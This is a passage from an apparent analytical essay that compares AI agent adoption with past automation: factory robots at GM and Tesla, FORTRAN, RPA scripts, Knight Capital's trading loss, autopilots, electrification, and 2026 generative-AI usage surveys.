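The true figure fell between the two. The economists warned that such analogies "do not prove anything" and instead assumed growth of 30 to 40% a year, close to what the industry expected. The outside view beat the inside view here, but a forecast based only on machine tools would have been about 40% too low.

The robots' limits were only part of the reason for the shortfall. The U.S. Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* also cites unrealistic hopes for productivity, old machinery that was hard to combine with robots, and plentiful workers who cost less than the machines. Japan, where labour was scarcer, had 176,000 robots in 1991.

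### Where the robots are now

Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029. China installed 354,000 of the robots in 2025, or 59%. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together installed about 130,000, and the rest of the world installed roughly a fifth of the total.

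A few industries buy most industrial robots. Electronics, cars, and metal and machinery accounted for 72% of China's installations, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). In the United States, carmakers accounted for 13,500 of about 38,000 installations, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

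Counting robots per worker changes the ranking of countries. Singapore had 818 per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024, Germany 449, Japan 446 and the United States 307. China had only 166 despite owning about two million robots, according to Home of Welding's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*. South Korea's figure is seven times China's, although manufacturers in both countries can buy much the same machines. Wages and the mix of industries evidently matter a great deal, so a forecast of agent adoption based only on what agents can do would miss such differences.

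### General Motors in the 1980s

Roger Smith, who led GM through the 1980s, said in 1980 that "automation came along just in time to save us," according to Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution*. GM planned to go from 302 robots in 1980 to 14,000 in 1990. More than a third of the 14,000 were to do assembly work, which only 17 of its robots did in 1980.

GM's Hamtramck plant in Detroit opened in 1985 with 260 robots. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile*, drawing on a book by the analyst Maryann Keller, reports that painting robots sprayed each other, the line stood still for hours while technicians fixed software, and faulty computer instructions put body parts on the wrong cars. The whole line stopped whenever one welding machine did. The journalists Paul Ingrassia and Joseph White, quoted in EVANNEX's *Excessive automation could hinder Model 3 production ramp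 at Tesla’s factory*, blamed GM for relying on new machines across the entire plant instead of introducing a few at a time with spare equipment. Monitoring didn't help much because, according to a student project at the University of Texas, the computers produced more data than workers had time to read.

GM then scaled back its automation plans. It had intended to build its next family cars using robot carts, instead of a moving assembly line, to carry each body between work stations, but the carts and their software were not ready, so it went back to the ordinary line. The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported that GM's two newest automated plants employed more people and were less productive than many of its American rivals' older factories. GM also built an axle factory in Saginaw, Michigan, that it eventually meant to run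 "lights-out", with no workers present, but it closed the factory in 1992 without reaching that goal.

GM's most productive American plant was NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota in California that used relatively little automation. But Toyota also reorganised the work there, putting people in teams and giving them more power to stop the line, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automation. Hamtramck's recovery is better evidence. The plant's manager, Larry Tibbitts, recalled that simply removing unproved and misapplied technology had improved production. Productivity rose 65% between 1986 and 1991, though Tibbitts gave most of the credit to involving employees.

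### Tesla's Model 3 line in 2018

Tesla repeated part of this experience three decades later, with better robots and a car designed for them. The Model 3 had one standard body frame, and its final assembly took fewer than 50 steps, about 70% fewer than usual. Even so, Tesla was making only 2,270 cars a week in April 2018, against a target of 5,000. Tesla (2018) told shareholders it had made a mistake by adding "too much automation too quickly". It had switched parts of the battery module line, part of the system for moving materials and two steps of final assembly to manual or semi-automated work.

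Tesla scrapped what Elon Musk called a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts", according to BloombergQuint's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3*. Musk also described a machine that used a vision system to place fibreglass mats on battery packs. It kept stopping the line because robots are bad at picking up fluff. Tests then showed that the mats did nothing to reduce noise, according to BGR, so Tesla could have removed the step instead of automating it.

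Tesla's main assembly line also depended on hundreds of robotic lifters to bring parts to the cars, and they broke down often. Even if each lifter works 99.9% of the time, a line that needs 300 of them will have all of them working only about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰, assuming independent breakdowns). To reach its target, Tesla quickly built a second, simpler line modelled on the one for its older cars. Cost and quality were about the same on both lines. Assembly labour and equipment made up only about 3% of the car's cost, so the extra robots could save little money.

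Stamping, body welding, painting, and motor and battery assembly stayed highly automated. In 1983, Hunt and Hunt had listed welding, painting and moving parts as the proven uses of robots, and assembly as a hope for the future. Thirty-five years later, robots could do more but still caused trouble in final assembly. That may be changing. In 2026, GM installed about 50 robot arms to help attach components at the same Hamtramck plant, now called Factory Zero, according to Slashdot's *GM Installs Robots At Flagship EV Factory After Laying Off 1,300 Workers*.

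### The cost of everything except the robot

The robot itself often accounts for less than half the cost of an installation. Hunt and Hunt reproduced 1982 estimates by William Tanner and William Adolfson, who had studied robots in the car industry for the US government. A single robot to load and unload a machine cost $55,000, or 44% of the $125,000 total for the installation. The rest included conveyors, design, controls, safety equipment, training and production lost during start-up. For a welding line with 12 robots, the robots cost $850,000 of the $2.5 million total, or 34%.

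This limits how much a cheaper robot can help. Robot prices fell to about a fifth of their 1990 level by 1999. If the price of the robot in the single installation had fallen that much while the other costs stayed fixed, the total would have dropped by only 35%, from $125,000 to $81,000. But the other costs can also fall. The International Federation of Robotics reports that easier programming and integration are now making robots cheaper to deploy and attracting new kinds of customers.

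### Fences and fixtures for an agent

One objection is that an agent needs none of this equipment. A factory has to buy each robot, find floor space for it and program its movements, while a vendor can copy an agent instantly and a customer can instruct it in words. An agent can also work out what a customer probably meant by a badly written request, whereas the robots of 1983 couldn't adjust to a part that was upside down. Those robots needed a rebuilt workplace largely because they lacked this flexibility.

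But some of the equipment around a robot has an equivalent in an office. A fence limits the harm a robot can do, and permissions do the same for an agent. A firm might let an agent pay only approved suppliers, and only up to $500. Permissions alone are not enough, since the agent can still pay the wrong approved supplier $400. A robot also has a fixture, which makes its task predictable. For an agent that pays invoices, a similar aid could be a rule that every invoice arrives in one format with an order number to match it against. Someone has to set up these rules, connect the agent to the accounts and decide who handles the exceptions.

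Programming already has good equivalents of the fixtures that hold parts in place for a factory robot. Programmers were keeping their code in a standard form, working on copies and running automatic tests before agents existed. This may be why agents have spread fastest in programming, much as robots spread first in spot welding. Other office work will need more preparation, though probably less than a factory does, because changing software is cheaper than moving factory equipment. Agents can also write some of the connecting software themselves, whereas early industrial robots like the Unimate couldn't build their own conveyors.

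Learning to use the machines may be the more lasting obstacle. Hunt and Hunt concluded from their interviews that a lack of understanding of existing robots would slow adoption more than a lack of new hardware. They also cited a 1978 survey of small firms that didn't use numerically controlled tools but could probably have benefited from them. More than 72% of those firms had never evaluated the technology. Sellers promoted robots as reprogrammable, but most buyers ran the same program over and over. Firms may likewise buy a general-purpose agent and trust it with only one job.

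### The lag and the pattern for agents

The robot history gives a very different forecast from the robotaxi history. If the Devin demonstration in March 2024 is the starting point, the robot history implies that unsupervised use of agents on short, repeated jobs should begin almost immediately. Lordstown automated nearly all of one task nine years after the first Unimate, which corresponds to 2033 for agents. Wide use would arrive by about 2062 in the most favourable industry and, if manufacturing is a fair guide to other sectors, by about 2084 across the leading country's economy.

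For long, varied tasks, the closest comparison is probably the lights-out factory, which runs without workers on site. GM gave up on its attempt 31 years after its first Unimate, and the same interval for agents ends in 2055. That date is almost certainly too pessimistic, because GM's robots could not adapt as agents can. The dates for wide use are probably also too late, because copying an agent costs little. The robot comparison is more believable for the order of events than for the dates. It implies that agents will do narrow jobs before varied ones, and that a few industries and countries will be far ahead of the others.

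## The case for earlier software automation as the reference class

Unlike robots and driverless cars, AI agents run on computers that customers already own. Customers can try an agent on last month's work before they rely on it, and can go back to the old version if an update causes trouble. On this view, robots and driverless cars took decades mostly because hardware is difficult, and agents should spread in years, as useful programs do.

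Four kinds of automation have long enough records to test this: compilers, scripts that operate office programs, automated share trading and aircraft autopilots. Their histories differ from one another more than those of cars and robots do.

### Compilers and "automatic programming"

A compiler translates instructions people can read into machine code, the elementary operations a processor carries out. In the early 1950s almost all programmers wrote machine code, or a thin shorthand for it, by hand. Most of them distrusted "automatic programming", their name for any tool that took over part of this work. John Backus led the IBM team that built FORTRAN, the first compiler to win over many of them. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalled that the earlier tools had made computers five to ten times slower, and that promoters had credited these clumsy clerical programs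 with "almost human abilities to understand the language and needs of the user".

In *Preliminary Report*, Backus et al. (1954) forecast that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging" and reduce the cost of solving a problem by more than half. Of every dollar spent on a typical problem, more than 25 cents went to people for coding and debugging and about 25 cents went to computer time for debugging, so removing both would save over 50 cents.

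FORTRAN did not eliminate debugging. In a 1978 talk, Backus, in *Transcript of Presentation*, put the old promise on a slide and added an exclamation mark after "debugging". The cost forecast was closer. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, cited records from an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract, where FORTRAN had cut the cost of programming and debugging by about three-quarters. Those two activities usually made up between half and three-quarters of the total cost, so the total would have fallen to between

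1 − 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 44% and 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 63%

of its old level. The promise to halve costs therefore came true only where programming had been more than two-thirds of the bill, and the evidence comes from the seller.

FORTRAN spread very quickly after IBM released it for its 704 computer in April 1957. A year later, more than half of 26 surveyed installations were using it for most of their problems, and by autumn 1958 it was producing over half of the machine code at about 60 installations. This happened even though copying software was hard work. Each copy needed about 2,000 punched cards, and two members of the FORTRAN team spent a night making one or two copies before the team switched to magnetic tape.

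FORTRAN programmers probably soon stopped reading most of the machine code, since checking it line by line would have used up the time the compiler saved them. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus et al., 1957) describes a user who wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours, which the computer turned into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The answer came out wrong, and the user found the faulty statement by studying the output, without looking at the computer's memory. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days. Measured by how long a skilled person needs, the compiler had done much of a three-day task unsupervised, though the user still did the part that required judgement.

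The FORTRAN compiler had bugs too, and IBM's team spent until late summer tracking down the ones customers reported. But a compiler given the same program twice produces the same machine code, so the team could reproduce a bug, fix it once and send the correction to every installation. Users could also check a program by running it on a problem whose answer they already knew. Their main worry was speed, which they could measure by timing the programs. Backus believed that customers might reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones.

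A simple compiler for algebra was running at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by May 1953. Unsupervised use began about four years after that demonstration, and wide use took another year. Programmers still tested their finished programs, but they stopped checking the compiler's translation.

### Scripts that operate office software

Robotic process automation (RPA) uses scripts that do what an office worker does on a screen, such as copying a figure from an email into an accounting form. Vendors were selling these scripts by the early 2000s, and the scripts could run unattended from the start. Interest in RPA surged in the late 2010s.

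The research firm Gartner (2018) forecast that spending on RPA software would grow from $680 million in 2018 to $2.4 billion in 2022. Gartner's *Market Share Analysis* (2024) put the actual figure for 2022 at $2.6 billion, which makes this a rare automation forecast that turned out too low. However, the growth rates that Gartner (2020) published imply that revenue in 2018 was already about $866 million, and that the forecast therefore overestimated growth. The market tripled from that base in four years, whereas Gartner had expected it to grow 3.5 times.

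Forecasts of the number of users are harder to score because the result depends on what counts as adoption. Gartner estimated that 60% of companies with revenue above $1 billion would have RPA by the end of 2018, and predicted 85% of large organisations by the end of 2022, a figure it later raised to 90%. *The robots are ready. Are you?*, a report by the consulting firm Deloitte based on a 2017 survey of more than 400 people, predicted near-universal adoption within five years if the trend continued. But only 3% of respondents worked for organisations that had scaled up to 50 or more "robots", the industry's term for running scripts. The share was 4% a year later, according to Deloitte's *Robotic roll-outs reap results* (2018), and 8% in 2019, according to *Number of organisations scaling automation doubles in 2019*. RPA had therefore passed a tenth of large companies by 2018 if a single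 script counts as adoption, but had not reached a tenth of Deloitte's respondents a year later if the threshold is 50 scripts.

The often-quoted failure rate of 30 to 50% for RPA projects is too poorly supported to use as a base rate. The figure comes from EY's *Get ready for robots* (2016), in which the consulting firm wrote that it had "seen as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". EY didn't give the number of projects or define failure. It also explained that companies often called it in after a first attempt had failed, so it probably saw more failures than a typical observer would. Three years later, EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) attributed the same range to "an EY study" and dropped the words "as many as".

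EY's account of why projects failed is more useful. Most office workers could automate a simple process after a day or two of training, but they needed at least two weeks of classes and then two to three months of supervised practice to write scripts fit for daily use. EY advised clients to automate the least valuable 70% of a process first, because automating the rest could double the time a project took. Deloitte found a similar gap between pilots and full implementation. In its survey, 63% of organisations said that RPA had taken longer to implement than they expected, although only 32 answered the question.

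Scripts also need repairs. *UFO2* (2025) reports that even reordering buttons or renaming a menu can break a script without anyone noticing, and *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation* (2025) adds that fixing scripts after an update takes skilled people considerable time. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) argues that the problem is overstated because major redesigns typically come only about once or twice a year, and cosmetic changes rarely affect the page structure that a well-written script relies on. Both views can be right. If a company runs 50 scripts on 50 different programs and each program has one major redesign a year, about one script breaks every week. Each script rarely needs fixing, but the company still has to employ someone to do the repairs.

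### Automated trading and the Knight Capital loss

In 1987 Thomas Peterffy's trading firm connected a computer to a Nasdaq terminal to trade shares automatically. Nasdaq objected that its rules required traders to type in their orders, so the firm built a machine to press the keys. By 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that high-frequency trading, in which computers place orders within fractions of a second, made up half or more of American share volume. Nobody could approve each order at that speed, so people set limits and watched the totals.

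Some predictions of automation in finance took decades to come true. The economist Fischer Black argued in 1971 that computers could run a stock exchange, but the New York Stock Exchange kept most of its trading on the floor until 2006. Individual firms could automate their own orders without waiting for the exchange's members to agree.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) details a software installation mistake whose cost became clear on 1 August 2012. Knight, a large broker, was installing new code on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter Power Peg used to detect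 when an order was complete, and it never retested the function.

When the market opened, Knight's old code kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Several safeguards might have stopped this. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the Power Peg error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too. Being able to roll back software is a large part of the case for fast deployment, but here the rollback increased the loss because engineers attempted it before they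 understood the fault.

The main legal protection, a 2010 SEC rule, was already in place. It required brokers to have controls that would block erroneous orders and orders exceeding a preset amount of capital, and the SEC found that Knight had broken it. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that fault but didn't review its controls as a whole. After the 2012 loss, American exchanges introduced kill switches, which cut off a malfunctioning firm, and since 2018 European rules have required trading firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Regulators accepted that programs would trade unsupervised and tried to limit how much a program could lose before it was stopped, rather than bringing back human approval of each order.

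### Autopilots and automatic landing

Aviation had an impressive demonstration of automation in 1914, when Lawrence Sperry flew past a crowd in Paris with his hands off the controls while a gyroscopic device kept the plane level. Airliners carried autopilots by the 1930s. In 1947 an American military transport crossed the Atlantic under automatic control, including the take-off and landing, and in 1965 a British Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown on a scheduled passenger flight. British engineers designed automatic landing systems to cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings, or seven nines of reliability.

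Sixty-one years later, airlines still put at least two pilots in the cockpit. In 2021 Airbus and the airline Cathay Pacific were working towards letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise by 2025 while the other rested, but this did not happen. A study for Europe's aviation regulator concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this was as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

Airlines keep pilots partly because the automation works only within limits, and people have to take over outside them. Automatic landing in fog, for example, requires suitable radio equipment on the ground. In 2009 a faulty altimeter on a Turkish Airlines flight approaching Amsterdam caused the automatic throttle to cut the engines to idle too early. The crew noticed the falling speed too late, and nine people died. The crash shows why pilots are still needed, but also that people monitoring a machine that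 rarely fails may not catch its failures in time.

Since 2020, some small aircraft have had a system that can choose an airport and land if the pilot is incapacitated. Regulators accept this much more readily than replacing a pilot who is able to fly, because the alternative is an aircraft that nobody is flying.

### What separated quick trust from lasting supervision

| Technology | Convincing demonstration | Paid use without supervision | Wide use | What people still do |
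|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers | 1953 | 1957 | 1958 | Test the finished program |
| Office scripts | Early 2000s | Early 2000s | By 2018, counting any use | Repair scripts and handle exceptions |
| Automated trading | 1987 | 1987 | By 2010 | Set limits and watch totals |
| Autopilot | 1914; passenger landing 1965 | Not on airliners | Not on airliners | Two pilots monitor every flight |

Determinism and testing may be necessary for people to trust software quickly, but they were not enough for autopilots. Determinism, meaning that the same input always gives the same result, is the usual explanation for trust in software, and it helped compilers a great deal by making their bugs reproducible. Autopilots are also highly predictable, and manufacturers test them far more thoroughly than IBM tested FORTRAN.

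The size of the possible loss explains more. Knight could have capped its loss at almost any figure by connecting its limits to its order system, but an airline has no similar way to cap the harm from a crash. A robotaxi also puts lives at risk, but unlike an aircraft in flight, it can usually stop and wait for help.

Liability supports the same conclusion. Programmers who trusted FORTRAN saved themselves work and suffered most of the consequences when it failed. Knight likewise bore its own trading losses, though its trades also moved prices for other investors. An airline that removed its pilots would save their wages while its passengers took most of the risk, so regulators decide whether it can. Four cases are too few to show which of these factors matters most, especially since the technology with the largest potential losses is also the one that puts the public at risk.

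### How far agents behave like ordinary software

Agents are delivered through the same channels as ordinary software but are less predictable. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) compared an agent with a robotic process automation (RPA) script on a real clerical job, logging in to a laboratory's website and downloading breast-scan reports for 69 patients. They ran both systems twice, a week apart.

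| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions about which reports to download | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.03 | $0.19 |
| Reports missed, first run | 0 of 71 | 5 of 71 |
| Reports missed, second run | 0 of 71 | 0 of 71 |

How the two systems failed matters more than the small gap in accuracy. The script downloaded five documents it should have skipped. The team traced these errors to a fault in how the script selected part of the page, which did not recur after they corrected it. But they could not explain why the agent missed five reports in one week and none the next.

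This is weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026, because the team used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly old model. The website also stayed the same throughout, so the team did not test the agent's main potential advantage, which is coping with a redesign that would break the script.

Inconsistency matters even when the average success rate is high. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) builds on a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at the same task. Suppose that two systems each succeed 90% of the time. One always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, so its average pass^8 is 90%. The other has an independent 10% chance of failing on every attempt at every task, which gives

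0.9⁸ ≈ 43%.

If a system consistently fails on the same tasks, a firm can find those tasks and give them to people. This doesn't work when failures are unpredictable, since a task that worked yesterday may fail today. Real agents probably fall somewhere between these two cases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that agents may also take different steps each time they do a task, which makes their work harder to audit.

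Firms can recover some of the lost predictability by having a model write an ordinary script once and then running the script. *Agentic Compilation* takes this approach, on the grounds that a script that stops is safer than an agent that continues past an unfamiliar screen, possibly doing damage. Scripts that break unnoticed, which *UFO2* describes, lack this advantage. The model acts roughly like a compiler, and people can test its output before relying on it. This works well for a job that a firm repeats thousands of times, but it saves little on one-off jobs, such as investigating an unusual complaint, because somebody would have to check a new script each time.

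Requests in English are also less precise than programs in FORTRAN. An agent has to guess at details that a programmer would have to specify exactly for a compiler, so it can do the wrong thing even when it follows every word of the request and passes every test.

### The lag for agents

If the clock starts with the Devin demonstration in March 2024, the four histories give these dates:

- Compilers took four years to reach unsupervised use and five to reach wide use, which implies 2028 and 2029 for agents.
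- Office scripts and automated trading ran unsupervised almost from the start. Wide use took at most about 15 years for scripts and 23 for trading, so agents would reach it by 2039 or 2047 at the latest.
- Airliners have not flown without pilots in the 61 years since the first automatic passenger landing, which puts unsupervised agents after 2085, if they come at all.

The compiler dates fit best where an agent edits a copy of a program and good tests exist, although agents are less consistent than compilers, so their deployment may take longer. Automated trading and office scripts are a closer match for routine payments under a firm spending limit. They suggest that narrow unsupervised use can begin at once, but that firms will take a decade or more to adopt it on a large scale. The autopilot is the better guide for work in which one mistake could kill people and nobody can pause the task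 to ask for help.

The range is so wide because "software" describes how a product reaches its users, while the length of supervision in these four histories depended mostly on how much harm an error could do and who would bear it. A forecaster who first groups agents' tasks by these two factors will get a much narrower range for each group than for agents as a whole.

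## The case for past general-purpose technologies as the reference class

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge that AI appears to have three marks of a general-purpose technology: wide diffusion, many follow-on innovations and continued improvement of the core technology. The usual examples of such technologies are steam engines, electric motors and computers. Firms had to reorganise around them, so they paid off much more slowly than FORTRAN, which spread within a year partly because a programmer could start using it without anyone else in the firm changing how they worked.

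If agents belong to this class, their customers determine how quickly they are deployed. A firm that buys an agent has to decide which jobs to hand over, retrain the people who did them, change who approves what and organize its records. A better model shortens only some of this work. The delays can last decades. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, and the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam made its largest contribution to British productivity growth after 1850.

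### How factories switched to electricity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), comparing the computer with the dynamo, or electric generator, which had also taken decades to change production.

Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to a History News Network column on David's paper. But *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* reports that at the turn of the century only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

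Warren Devine, whose history David drew on, described three stages in *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing*:

1. Line-shaft drive. In a steam factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else.
2. Group drive. Owners divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. This arrangement remained common until the First World War.
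3. Unit drive. Every machine got its own motor, and the shafts disappeared. Unit drive became widespread in the 1920s.

The first stage brought little benefit because the building stayed the same. Steam factories had many floors stacked around the engine, and all the belts ran at one speed. Unit drive let architects design lighter, single-storey factories, and managers could line up machines in the order that work passed through them, as *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* explains. Workers could also stop one machine for repairs without stopping the ones around it. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concluded that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output manufacturers got from the same labour and capital.

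Figures from Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, show how fast motors spread through American factories:

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory horsepower |
|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% |
| 1899 | 5% |
| 1904 | 12% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1914 | 39% |

Electric motors first supplied more than a tenth of factory power in about 1903, some 22 years after the first generating stations. David estimated that their share reached half around 1920. Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee that factory redesign came later than the motors, mostly after 1914–17. David attributed about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to the spread of motors.

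His main explanation for the wait was that owners had little reason to demolish steam-powered factories that still worked. Electrification therefore went fastest in growing industries that were putting up new buildings anyway. By analogy, start-ups with no existing procedures should be the first to organise around agents, and established firms should follow as their old systems wear out.

David's comparison implied that computers would eventually raise productivity too, and American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s and stay high for about a decade. Some sceptics missed the change while it was happening. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 the internet would prove to have had no greater effect on the economy than the fax machine. The country was already well into a productivity boom driven by information technology (Smith, 2026, *What the AI boom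 is doing for Americans*). Other critics objected that electrification and computerisation had little in common, and David answered them with further evidence in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*. Even if he was right, his comparison covers only two technologies.

### How long technologies take to reach a country

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examines 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It finds that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that the lag was shorter for newer technologies.

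The economists could not look up most arrival dates, so they inferred them from how usage grew. Use of a given technology follows a similar curve over time in every country. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri explain in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) that a country's curve may lie further to the right, which means the technology arrived later, or lower down, which means people use it less intensively even after it arrives. The rightward shift gives the adoption lag.

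A later study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, found a fairly similar average lag of 41 years across 139 countries and 31 technologies, including newer digital and energy ones. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that gaps in use between countries closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

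It would be wrong to forecast agents' arrival by adding 45 years to 2024, because that figure averages over many poor countries that received each technology long after its inventors' country did. It also measures when a technology arrives, and a vendor can offer an agent in most of the world on the day of release. The research on intensity of use is more relevant. The later study found that developing economies used technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies did, so agents could be available everywhere and still do far more work in some countries than in others.

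### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that a useful technology can at first appear to make an economy less productive, because firms have to invest in new procedures and skills before the technology pays off, and national accounts mostly don't count these investments as output.

Suppose that an insurer's 100 employees process 10,000 claims a month. The insurer moves ten of them to redesigning the work around agents, and the other 90 process 9,000 claims. Measured output per worker falls by 10%, although the ten are producing something valuable. A year later, the ten return to processing claims, and the firm processes 12,000 a month. Measured productivity is now 33% above its low point. That overstates the improvement, because the statistics included the ten salaries as a cost but left the redesign out of output.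 A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, forming a J.

The three economists estimated that, with such hidden investments in computers and software included, American total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the official measure. Some of the early dip can also be real. *What will AI mean for the labour market?*, a Federal Reserve speech in World Commerce Review, cites evidence that manufacturers lose output while they adjust to a new technology, and that those that persist make larger gains later.

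The New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics (2026) has applied the J-curve to AI. The curve is hard to use for forecasting because weak productivity figures fit both a technology that will soon raise productivity and one that never will. To tell them apart, a forecaster has to find out whether firms are reorganising.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the fullest case for grouping AI with past general-purpose technologies. They use "normal" to mean that people and institutions will absorb AI gradually and remain in control of it. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet.

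The argument for this reference class depends on separating stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces methods and capabilities, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion begins with early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps with AI (an example from the slides of Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* talk), and ends with adaptation, when people and organisations change what they do. Each stage has its own speed, so rapid invention can coexist with slow adaptation.

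Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's diffusion to lag decades behind its capabilities where mistakes could do serious harm, for several reasons. Exams and benchmarks measure progress in methods and are poor guides to whether a product is useful. Regulators and professional institutions limit how fast anyone can introduce a system that might hurt people. Developers also need experience from real use to make a product dependable, and in dangerous settings they can safely gain that experience only gradually. One of their examples, a tool for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), looked accurate in the developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms.

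One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Gradual arrival indeed doesn't imply continuity, but it is what matters for forecasting dates, and the reply concedes much of it.

A more direct challenge is that agents may not require much reorganisation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that firms would struggle to fit the limited systems of the time into their work, but could easily take on a "drop-in remote worker" that used a computer as an employee does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly argued in late 2025 that if AI systems really were like people, firms would adopt them faster than they hire, because an AI system could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes. Agents could also help with their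 own adoption by writing connecting software, cleaning up records and training staff.

The history of electricity supports both sides. Replacing a steam engine with a large electric motor was also a drop-in change, and factory owners gained very little from it. But energy was a small part of a factory's costs, whereas pay and benefits make up 52.7% of the value of American business output, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A firm could therefore save a great deal by replacing labour even if it redesigned nothing. The reply is strongest for jobs that people already do remotely, with written instructions and results that a manager can judge. It is weaker where the law requires a named person to take responsibility, because a faster agent does not speed up that step.

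Narayanan and Kapoor have since written *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster change. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a far more capable general system, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They still disagree, mostly about when that will happen. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned that readers who adopted their view because one new model disappointed them had probably misunderstood it, since their thesis concerns adoption and doesn't require models to stop improving.

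### Wide but shallow use in 2026

People took up generative AI much faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. In the third quarter of 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 44.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. They estimated that adoption had reached about 20% for the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and for the personal computer three years after IBM launched its first model. By August 2026, the share using generative AI was 60.8%, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

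Price explains part of the difference. An early personal computer cost thousands of dollars, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. Adoption also means little more than having used the technology at all, and generative AI accounted for only 5.3% of working hours in August.

That share has not risen steadily, either. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that in May 45.2% of workers had used generative AI for their jobs, and that it took up 6.3% of working hours. By August the share of workers had dropped to 40.5%, almost the same as in November 2025 (40.7%). Models improved a great deal over those nine months, so this is some evidence that model capability isn't what holds most workers back. The evidence isn't strong, because survey results fluctuate and a worker who gives an agent ten times as much to do still counts as one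 user.

AI use is also spread thinly across jobs. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. Fewer than 3% of individual job tasks have at least half of workers using AI for them. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) note in the underlying paper that people who do very similar work differ widely in whether they use AI at all. If one accountant uses it and the next doesn't, the obstacle is probably habits, training or company rules as much as the technology.

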